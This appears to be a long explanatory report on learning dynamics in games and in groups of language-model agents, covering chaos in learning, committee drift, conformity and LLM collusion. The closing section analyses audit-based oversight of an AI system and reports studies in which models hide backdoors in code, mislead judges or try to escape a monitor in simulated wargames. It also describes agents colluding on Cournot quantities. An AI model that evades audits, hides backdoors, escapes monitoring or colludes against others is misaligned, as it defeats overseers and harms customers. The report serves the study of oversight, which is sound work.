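Two players can fail to settle down because when one learns something and changes how they play, the other should change too. If Ann notices that Bob favours rock, she plays more paper, and what Bob has learned about her is out of date. Under some learning rules, the two keep adjusting to each other forever, and their strategies can move chaotically.

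### A chase through rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors after changing the rule for ties. A win is still worth 1 point and a loss −1, but in a tie one player gains ε points and the other loses ε. The paper compares this to two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. Viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, and if both companies show the same kind of programme, the one that is better at making it gains viewers.

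Each player has a mixed strategy and shifts weight towards moves that do better than that player's average. For rock, the rule is:

growth of rock's share = rock's share × (rock's payoff − average payoff)

The payoffs are averages against the opponent's current strategy. The same rule applies to paper and scissors. The rule assumes that players change their strategies slowly, over many rounds, so that luck in single rounds averages out.

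Suppose ties pay nothing, Ann mixes evenly, and Bob plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Both players adjust continuously, but the chase is easier to follow in turns:

1. Ann's paper earns an average of 0.25 points against Bob, her rock earns 0, and her scissors lose 0.25. She plays more paper and fewer scissors.
2. Ann's extra paper makes scissors Bob's best move, so he shifts towards scissors.
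3. Ann shifts towards rock.
4. Bob shifts towards paper.
5. Ann shifts towards scissors.
6. Bob shifts towards rock, which is roughly where he started.

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability, but they never reach it. Sato and colleagues show that the equations for the players' learning have the same structure as those of planetary motion without friction, so the players circle the equilibrium much as a planet circles the sun.

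When ties score zero, the circling is regular. It may never repeat exactly, but a small change in the players' starting strategies keeps them close to the original path. When ties have a nonzero score, the motion can be regular or chaotic depending on where the players start. In one set of simulations, the first player began with 50 percent rock and very little paper. With ε = 0.25, the motion was chaotic if the initial share of paper was 1, 2 or 3 percent, but regular if it was 4 or 5 percent. With ε = 0.5, 4 percent also led to chaos. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that it is generally impossible to tell them apart without calculating the path.

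Adding a player can cause chaos, just as rewarding ties can. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports chaos in ordinary rock-paper-scissors when each of three players plays the other two.

The game is no longer zero-sum if one player gains more from ties than the other loses. With tie payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05, each player plays almost only one move for a while, then switches, always in the order rock, paper, scissors. These stretches grow longer on average, but irregularly. An observer could therefore predict which move a player will favour next, but not when the player will switch.

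### Games with many moves

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case. To find out, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players learning randomly generated games with 50 moves each. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it after each step:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's payoff against the opponent's current strategy

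The probability of choosing a move is then proportional to exp(β × score). This is the quantal response formula, with β in place of λ and a record of past payoffs in place of expected ones. The outcome depends mainly on three numbers:

- **Memory loss, α.** At α = 0, the player weighs all past payoffs equally, and at α = 1 only the latest one counts. At α = 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight in about seven steps, and at α = 0.01 in about 69.
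- **Intensity of choice, β.** The larger β is, the more strongly a player favours moves with higher scores.
- **Payoff correlation, Γ.** At Γ = −1, the game is zero-sum. At Γ = 0, the players' payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

If the players adjust slowly, α and β matter only through their ratio, α/β. Suppose one move always earns 1 point more than another. Its score eventually becomes 1/α higher, so the player is exp(β/α) times as likely to choose it as the other. That is about 1.6 times as likely if α/β is 2, and 148 times if α/β is 0.2. Players with a small ratio therefore react very strongly to a lasting advantage, which gives their opponents a reason to react strongly too.

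| | Opposed payoffs (Γ below 0) | Shared interests (Γ above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short memory (large α/β)** | One fixed point | One fixed point |
| **Long memory (small α/β)** | Cycles and chaos | Many fixed points |

A fixed point is a pair of strategies that no longer change. When a game has many fixed points, the players settle at one of them, but an observer can't predict which one without knowing how they started. Games where the two players' payoffs are unrelated (Γ near 0) lie on the border between the two columns, and cycles are common there.

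Two-player games that are exactly zero-sum are an exception to the chaos in the lower left of the table. In the mathematical limit of very many moves, play in these games settles down if the players forget even slightly. Forgetting acts like friction, because it keeps pulling the players back towards random play. The players in Sato and colleagues' game never forget, so their chaos may depend on perfect memory.

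Chaos in these large games can be much harder to forecast than chaos in small ones. The difficulty depends on the dimension of the chaos, roughly the number of independent quantities an observer would have to track. If the dimension is low, the observer can look for a similar moment in the past and see what happened next. According to Sato and colleagues, this takes an enormous amount of data above about five dimensions. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports low-dimensional chaos even with two moves per player. Galla and Farmer found chaos of very high dimension, particularly when players had long memories and moderately opposed payoffs (Γ around −0.6). They don't know why the dimension peaks there.

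In the high-dimensional cases, a move's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become large. So a long record without a certain move is poor evidence that the player will never make it.

It is less clear how often real players learn like this. Galla and Farmer note that values of α and β fitted to people's play in laboratory games lie near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used games with only a few moves.

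### Games with many players

Settling down gets harder as the number of players grows. For unrelated payoffs and very many moves, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculate that p players reach a single stable fixed point only if:

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

Here e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. With the same β, ten players would have to forget about three times as fast as two players to settle down. The exception for zero-sum games doesn't apply to more than two players, who can behave chaotically even if they forget a little.

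Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos may be normal in complicated games with many competing players. Their simulations only partly test this, because the payoff tables quickly become too large. A game in which ten players each choose from ten moves has 100 billion payoffs. In five-player simulations, they could give each player only four moves to choose from, and play settled down somewhat more often than the formula predicted.

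*Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, July 2026) studies the reverse case, in which many players have only two actions each. In every round, each player picks one action and uses it in a two-player game against each of the others. If neither action has a built-in advantage and payoffs are on a standard scale, play settles down when α/β is above (1 + Γ)/2. At Γ = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In a simulated game with 100 players, everyone ended up choosing each action half the time when the ratio was 0.3, but play never settled when the ratio was 0.1 and the payoffs were the same.

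The formula also shows that adding players doesn't always lead to chaos. When each pair plays a zero-sum game (Γ = −1), the threshold is zero, so even a very large group settles down with any memory loss at all. These games differ from the many-player zero-sum games that Sanders and colleagues studied, where each payoff depends on everyone's move at once.

Chan and Galla then gave each player a random built-in advantage for one action. This made play more stable, and a game with α/β = 0.2 settled down. The result shows that the random payoffs in all these models are a weakness. Many real situations, like games with a dominant strategy, have some clearly bad options and a few good ones, so random games probably overstate how common chaos is.

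Players who reach a fixed point aren't necessarily playing well, either. Chan and Galla note that a fixed point generally isn't a Nash equilibrium, because players who forget keep choosing inferior moves some of the time.

### What remains predictable

Chaos still allows short forecasts. In Sato and colleagues' game with ε = 0.25, the fastest measured divergence rate was 0.049 per unit of time. In one unit, the probability of playing a rare move that scores 1 point above average grows by a factor of about 2.7. An observer who knows the players' probabilities to within 0.001 could forecast them to within 0.1 for about 94 units. Measuring those probabilities ten times more accurately would add only 47 units.

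Long-run average payoffs can also be predictable, even when the players' strategies are not. In the zero-sum version of the game, every path gives the players the same average payoff as the Nash equilibrium, so the player who gains 0.25 points from each tie averages about 0.083 points a round. However, payoffs swing more widely along the way than they would at equilibrium.

Chaos can leave players worse off on average than they would be at equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes how this can happen to players with closely aligned interests who learn in steps of fixed size. Their behavior can become chaotic, and they do worse because they persistently fail to coordinate.

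The size of the swings is partly predictable too. Galla and Farmer found that large changes in payoffs come in bursts separated by quiet periods, as in financial markets. An observer who has just seen a large change should expect more large changes soon, even without knowing their direction.

### Does better reasoning stop the chase?

A clever player could predict and exploit an opponent whose strategy cycles regularly, so Sato and colleagues argue that regular cycling is a sign of crude learning. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or become chaotic, since neither outcome leaves anything to exploit. If they are right, better reasoning could make a pair of players either much easier or much harder to predict.

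This is only a conjecture, and there is some evidence of a third possibility, stable cycles. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups of people play a relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups moved in stable cycles, though some economists had expected this kind of reasoning to bring players to equilibrium. The players reasoned only about two steps ahead, so deeper reasoners might behave differently.

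### Do language models adapt within a game?

The theory describes players who adapt gradually to past payoffs. Playing a game doesn't change a deployed language model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model can adapt only through its context, the text it receives before each move, which usually includes a record of earlier rounds.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that language models hardly adapt. He tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, type of training and prompt wording.

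In the main experiment, four copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round. A token paid into the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing benefited the group but cost the contributor 0.6 tokens. People in an earlier experiment reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size, and no combination of settings matched the human decline.

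Teo also told the models the others' average contribution and asked them to respond. For every extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, much like people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

Teo then changed what the players knew about the end of the game. The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain than when the number of rounds was known. But when told explicitly that a round was the last, it kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. He concludes that the models recall a depth of reasoning that suits the type of game and stick to it, without working out what the current round requires.

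The experiment doesn't really establish this, because we would also expect steady contributions from players who adapt to one another and have reached a fixed point. For example, if each player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, players who all contribute 10 tokens will keep doing so. A better test would pair the model with players whose contributions change on a fixed schedule.

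The public goods game can't measure depth of reasoning either, because selfish players at every level from 1 upwards would contribute nothing, just as they would all defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Teo measured depth in the two-thirds guessing game, but the models played it only once, so the results can't show whether they revise their depth between rounds. The largest model's answer is also hard to classify. It guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is the result of multiplying 100, instead of 50, by two-thirds twice.

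Newer models respond to earlier rounds, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it played close to tit-for-tat in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas. Some also respond to a known last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did by defecting. But neither result shows whether models adjust gradually to payoffs, as the theory assumes.

### If models do not adapt

If a model plays the same mixed strategy in every round, an observer with a long enough record can learn how often it plays each move. Two such models can't produce the chaos described above, because neither changes its strategy. But an opponent that learns can find the best response and keep using it.

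A model can also follow a fixed rule for reacting to recent moves. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, will take turns defecting forever after a single accidental defection. If two players use fixed, non-random rules and remember only a limited number of rounds, they must eventually repeat themselves, because the number of possible histories they can remember is finite. But the repetition may come too late to help an observer. If each player has two actions, there are four possible histories of one round and about a trillion of 20 rounds.

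### Memory and retraining

Agents that keep notes from one game to the next are closer to the learners in the theory. An agent that records which moves worked well, and gives old results almost as much weight as new ones, has a low α. If it also reacts strongly to those records, it falls in the region where competing players tend to become chaotic. Deleting old notes would raise α and might help agents settle down, but they would also lose useful experience. These predictions are extrapolated from simple equations, and whether small differences grow in groups of models still needs to be measured directly.

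Retraining changes a model's weights, so models can learn from each other even if none adapts during a game. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a simple case in which predictions affect the outcome. For example, if several navigation services predict that a road will be clear, drivers will take it and it will fill up. The services then learn from the new traffic and change their predictions, which shifts the traffic again.

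In Piliouras and Yu's model, each predictor repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its error. If the adjustments are small enough, the predictors converge to a point where none can improve. But for any fixed adjustment size, the system can become chaotic if the predictors' combined influence on the outcome is large enough. Smaller adjustments therefore allow more predictors to coexist without chaos, but in some settings adding enough predictors still causes it. A single predictor with enough influence can also cause chaos.

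The proof covers linear predictors, which add up weighted inputs, so it doesn't carry over to language models. Developers also retrain on many kinds of data, only some of which reflects what other models have done. They release new versions in large, infrequent steps, which could make overshooting worse, but they can test each version before it interacts with other models.

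## Do groups of language models amplify small differences or settle into patterns?

Groups of language models do both. Committees of models can reach a different decision after a harmless change of wording, while other groups settle into predictable patterns. Both can happen in the same group when a small early difference determines which pattern it settles into.

### Committees that drift apart

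Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five language-model agents. Each committee spent 20 rounds discussing a policy question with three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option. The 12 questions covered subjects such as health, immigration and climate.

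One experiment used a committee running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with every source of randomness removed, so that the same input always produced the same discussion. The researchers gave the committee 20 versions of each question: the original, ten rephrasings and nine with different formatting. They checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. On nearly all the questions, the discussions of different versions moved further apart as the rounds went on, and the committee's decision often changed with the version. Rounding errors that vary between runs can't explain this, because repeated runs were identical.

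Shimao and colleagues define a question's fragility as the share of its versions that don't lead to the most common decision. At a fragility of 0.60, the most common decision appears in only 8 of the 20 versions. With three options, fragility can't go above 0.65, so 0.60 is near the maximum. Fragility was especially high for four of the 12 questions.

Some of this variation comes from the individual agents. When they judged the question once, without discussion, rewording it could still change the decision, but usually less often than with discussion. Discussion therefore seems to amplify existing differences.

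### How fast the gap grows

To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and compared these averages between runs:

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, p_i(t) is the committee's average preference in round t of run i, and D(t) is the average distance between two runs. For example, if the committee splits its support 50/30/20 between the options in one run and 40/40/20 in another, the distance is 0.14. The divergence rate λ is the slope of log D(t) over rounds 3 to 20, and the distance doubles every 0.693/λ rounds.

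The rates in the table come from a different experiment, in which the researchers repeatedly ran commercial models on one health question. The runs differed even though the prompt was identical each time and the temperature was zero. The single-model committees used GPT-4.1 mini, and the mixed committees combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

| Committee | Divergence rate | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
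|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 7 rounds | 5 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.052 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

The committee whose runs diverged most slowly would finish before the gap between them had doubled. Giving the agents roles, such as defending rights or welfare, sped up the divergence in the single-model committee but slowed it in the mixed one, so a more varied committee is not always less stable.

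The chair, whose role was to bring the arguments together, seems to contribute most to divergence. On the health question, removing the chair's instructions reduced the divergence rate more than removing any other role. Removing them also reduced the rate on the other four questions, although the effect was clear on only one of those four.

The divergence rate also depended on how many recent arguments each agent saw. Cutting this from the usual 15 to three lowered the rate on all four questions tested, probably because agents had fewer old arguments to repeat and react to. This fits the theory that players who forget faster are more likely to settle down, although these agents were not learning from payoffs.

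Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. The distance between two committees' preferences can never exceed 1.41, so the gap can't keep growing exponentially. D(t) would also rise if each committee settled on a decision but the decisions differed between runs. The commercial runs are weaker evidence than the Qwen runs because they contained noise throughout, so part of the gap may not have grown from small early differences.

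The experiments also say little about competition. Committee members share a task and have no payoffs, so they gain nothing by surprising each other.

### From a near-tie to a different decision

A discussion can change course when two candidates for the next token have almost the same score. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) replayed a recorded Qwen discussion, altered the model's internal state at a single token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

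The text changed in 11.8 percent of the 5,120 trials where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead. Some of the alterations to the model's internal state were unrealistically large, up to the size of the state itself. Without the two largest sizes, the rate at near-ties fell to 3.7 percent.

As with a single model, the rest of the agent's message then follows from the changed token. In a committee, the change can go on to affect the decision in three steps:

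1. The message enters the transcript that the other agents read.
2. A later agent responds to the new text and changes its preferences.
3. The changed preferences carry through to the final decision.

The process can stop at any step. The researchers continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all of them, but an agent's preference or the decision changed in only four, including three in which the final decision changed. This shows that one token can change a decision, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose discussions whose text had already changed. They also didn't compare the groups with a single model working alone, which might be just as sensitive.

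### Steady play and predictable play

Messages between players can make their actions steadier. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small open-weight models in four ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half the matches, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before every round. Economists call these messages cheap talk because they cost nothing and don't commit the sender to anything. On average, players switched actions between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them.

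A player that switches often can still be easy to predict. Without messages, Qwen changed its action after every round in 92 percent of its matches, so an observer could forecast its next action by naming the opposite of its last one. The table shows the average accuracy of a simple forecast over the four games. The forecast is "switch" for Qwen and Granite without messages and "repeat" in all other cases.

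| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Forecast right without messages | Forecast right with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 94% | 89% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 68% | 83% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 63% | 71% |

Averaged over the four models, the forecast would be right 79 percent of the time without messages and 81 percent with them. Messages made two models easier to predict and two slightly harder, even though all four switched less. Lorè and colleagues say that switching is not a measure of general predictability.

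The messages had a clearer effect on the game results. Both players chose the cooperative action more often, and each gained an average of 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game. But some of the steadying effect had little to do with the messages' content. In replays of Qwen's matches, its partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points, but unrelated text also reduced it by 7.

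The effect also depended on the story around the game. Messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five, all with a social or team story. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) found similar exceptions in the prisoner's dilemma at temperature zero, where random sampling can't be the cause. Falcon and Gemma played steadily without messages in every story, but became less steady with messages in the social one.

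In random networks of 50 agents, one-word messages made the average level of cooperation less steady for Qwen and Gemma than it was with no messages. The effects were small and come from only ten networks per model.

### Following the majority

In some groups, an observer can use individual agents' responses to work out where the whole group may settle. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 50 copies of a model one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and gave no reasons.

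The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the first opinion's lead, which runs from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

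Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if 95 percent of the group holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6 percent of the time, so the group stays with the second opinion even though each agent leans towards the first.

A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the agents' own leaning is weak enough:

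|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested the rule by starting groups with 95 percent of agents holding the opinion they leaned against. The rule correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the one they favoured.

Small differences matter most near a tipping point. On one question about gender, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided always moved to the same side. When 90 percent of agents started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. When 70 percent started there, some groups became nearly unanimous for one opinion and some for the other. An observer could predict that such a group would nearly agree, but not which opinion it would settle on.

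An outsider can use these tipping points to change a group's opinion. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, and the group switched sides. It kept its new opinion after they removed the added agents. In some cases, they say, adding less than 10 percent of the group's size would be enough. An overseer who examined the group afterwards would find only ordinary agents and no sign of what had changed their opinion.

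De Marzo and colleagues call these states "collective misalignment", but that is too strong a term for a group holding the opinion its members lean against, and some of the pairs were harmless, such as pizza and pasta. The experiment also encourages conformity, since the agents' only information was a list of opinions. The researchers turned reasoning off or down for several models, so the same models might follow the majority less if they could reason first.

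### Conversations that stop exploring

Groups can also settle into a narrow range of subjects when nobody gives them a topic. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers turned every ten rounds of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between embeddings. A distance of 0 means two texts have essentially the same meaning by this measure.

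The agents kept using new words, but the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its opening. Separate conversations also stayed fairly close to each other. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, ranged about 0.14 more widely.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, including different prompts, mixed models, larger groups and no memory. None reliably broadened the conversations while keeping them coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36 times as large but narrowed its range of meanings. Training a model to be more varied made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one repeated different nonsense.

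"Collapse" may be too strong a word. The variety of meanings within equal amounts of text fell by only 0.02, on a scale that runs up to 1, between the early and late parts of a conversation. The group may also not be the cause, because a single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way.

The distance at which a conversation levels off is also hard to forecast precisely. A formula fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted it with an average error of 0.06. The distances varied between conversations by about that much, so always guessing the average distance might have worked as well.

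These results are consistent with the committee experiments, because a committee can discuss the same three options for 20 rounds and still choose a different one each time. Knowing what a group will discuss therefore doesn't help much in predicting what it will decide.

### Cooperation between competitors

Two agents with competing interests can settle on a pattern that benefits both but harms others. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, in which players choose quantities and the total determines the price. In one two-player version, an agent's payoff is:

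x · (15 − X)

Here x is the agent's own quantity and X is the total. The same formula describes two firms that have no production costs and sell at a price of 15 − X. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 units and earns 25. If both cut production to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. But a firm that expects the other to produce 3.75 could earn 31.6 by producing 5.625, so each has a reason to break the arrangement by producing more.

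In Yao and colleagues' example, both agents began with a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75. When the researchers made the second agent overproduce, the first retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the second cut back. Cooperation faded near the end. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 an agent played 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

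The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt:

- Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium.
- Agents told to maximise their total over a known number of rounds changed their quantities very slowly.
- Agents not told how many rounds there were behaved unstably.
- Agents cooperated when the prompt supplied strategic advice.

In a related game about sharing a resource, the prompt explained why low bids would benefit everyone and told the agent to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, but agents given a prompt like this are partly following instructions when they cooperate.

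In larger groups, the agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but played erratically when they saw only the total. The price depends only on the total, so they could calculate their payoffs either way, but they may have needed to see individual actions to tell who was cooperating.

Yao and colleagues call the cooperative result a social optimum, but they count only the players' payoffs. If the players are firms, cooperation means their customers pay 7.5 per unit instead of 5, and economists would call it collusion. Yao and colleagues cite *Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) as evidence that agents in some markets reach prices above the competitive level. A regulator might want to prevent such prices even if they are easy to forecast.

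### Hundreds of agents

Large groups can settle into a pattern that is bad for the players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and then turn them into code. In half the prompts they asked for strategies that served the group, and in the other half for selfish ones. Because the code could play without calling a model in every round, the researchers could test groups of up to 256 players.

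They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. Users repeatedly compared their results with someone else's and tended to copy whoever had earned more. The table shows the total reward after 2,000 generations, where 0 percent is the lowest possible total and 100 percent the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
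| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish strategies. Small groups did better partly because some happened to contain only cooperators. Those groups earned a lot, so other users copied them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only cooperators by chance.

Group size also changed the incentives, at least in the public goods game. A player who contributed 1 point got back half a point in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Free riding was more profitable in the larger group, so the result doesn't show how group size would affect players if their incentives stayed the same.

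Some groups were sensitive to small changes in their membership. In the public goods game, the total reward for Claude's and GPT's strategies fell sharply once the share of collective strategies dropped to around 40 percent. Many of these strategies cooperated only if enough others did, so a few extra selfish players could make the rest stop cooperating.

The simulation is too simple to predict how real users would behave. Its users cared only about payoffs, and its agents couldn't communicate or revise their strategies. The results also depended on how readily users copied each other, although the larger groups remained at greater risk of a bad result.

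### Which groups drift and which settle

These studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Lorè and colleagues counted changes within a match, while Shimao and colleagues measured differences between runs. If one pair of agents always cooperates and an identical pair always defects, nothing changes within either match, but there is a large difference between them. Messages could therefore make each match steadier without making it easier to forecast which pattern the players will settle on.

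The number of rounds affects both processes. At a divergence rate of 0.022, a gap grows by a factor of only 1.5 over 17 rounds, but it would grow by a factor of 9 over 100 rounds if the rate held and the gap started small enough. A group that follows the majority needs enough rounds to reach one of its stable states. Stopping a discussion early may therefore prevent drift in one group but leave another undecided.

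Shorter memory seems to slow drift, but it doesn't stop groups from getting stuck. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory, yet they stayed on the side they were biased against because the current majority still reflected past events. Kong and colleagues' agents also stayed within a narrow range without long-term memory.

Mixing models has no consistent effect either. It made committees without roles drift more but did not broaden open conversations. A developer can't assume that adding a second company's model will make a group more stable or more original.

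None of these experiments shows whether frontier models with opposed interests would drift apart in a long contest. The games with opposed interests used small models, fixed code or a few short matches, while the clearest evidence of drift comes from cooperative discussion.

An overseer can test a group by running it several times on reworded versions of the same question. If the group reaches one decision on 60 percent of versions and another on 40 percent, five runs will all agree only about 9 percent of the time, so the test will usually reveal the inconsistency. The test is much less useful when one of the decisions is rare. If only 5 percent of versions lead to a different decision, five runs will all agree 77 percent of the time.

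## How large a gap in strategic skill can human oversight withstand?

Human oversight can withstand a large gap in strategic skill if the rules strongly favour the overseer, but only a small one if they don't. Nobody has a reliable figure for the limit, because most of the evidence comes from chess, Go and staged debates. These contests do show how much an advantage in material, time or information helps against a better player.

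### An inspection game

Suppose an AI system handles a stream of payments and the overseer can audit only some of them. The system can break the rules on any payment. A violation gains it 10 points if the overseer misses it and costs it 40 points if the overseer catches it. Let a be the share of payments the overseer audits, and d the chance that an audit reveals a violation. The system's average gain from a violation is:

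10(1 − ad) − 40ad = 10 − 50ad

This is negative only if ad is above 0.2. The overseer therefore has to audit more when detection is worse:

| Detection rate | Share of cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 30% | 67% |
| Below 20% | No audit rate is enough |

A more skilled system will probably hide its violations better, which lowers the detection rate. The overseer can make up for this at first by auditing more, but once the detection rate falls below 20 percent, even auditing everything fails. Oversight could therefore seem to work well as the gap in skill grows and then stop working.

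The skill gap at which oversight fails depends on the stakes. If a violation gains g when it goes uncaught and brings a penalty of c when caught, auditing deters it only when the probability of catching it, ad, is above g / (g + c). With a gain of 10, raising the penalty from 40 to 190 lowers this threshold from 20 to 5 percent. But if the gain rises to 1,000 and the penalty stays at 40, the threshold is 96 percent.

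The system should be able to predict how often the overseer audits, but not which payments it will audit. Knowing the rate lets the system work out that violations aren't worthwhile, while knowing which payments will be audited would let it break the rules on all the others. The overseer also has to keep auditing when the audits find nothing, which is what happens when deterrence works. Cutting the audits to save money gives the system a reason to start violating the rules, so a binding commitment to the audit rate helps.

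The model's most important assumption is that the AI system weighs penalties. Developers can retrain a system or shut it down, but it is unclear whether a given system treats either as a penalty. Penalties also can't deter violations that come from confusion, and they may not deter a system that expects its violation to put it beyond the overseer's reach.

Audits can still be useful against a system that ignores penalties. If each violation has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the overseer has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 violations. This is reassuring if the violations are small thefts, but not if the first one does irreversible damage.

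### Separate ratings for overseer and system

The inspection game takes the detection rate as given. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as both sides become more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them before it eliminates too many of them.
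- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer picks the one it believes.
- **Backdoor Code.** A model hides harmful behaviour in a program, and the overseer inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the story and decides who won.

Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the system. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill in each role to be flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as general rating increased, and level off once models played perfectly.

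The two roles often improved at different rates. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped the attacker more than the defender. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but they weren't better at hiding them.

Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's:

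| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, using whatever number of steps works best. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A single direct check would do no better than the figures in the table. The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

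The estimates also depend on the straight lines continuing beyond the data. The models in the study span only 274 points, from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in early 2025, so the researchers could not observe a 400-point gap.

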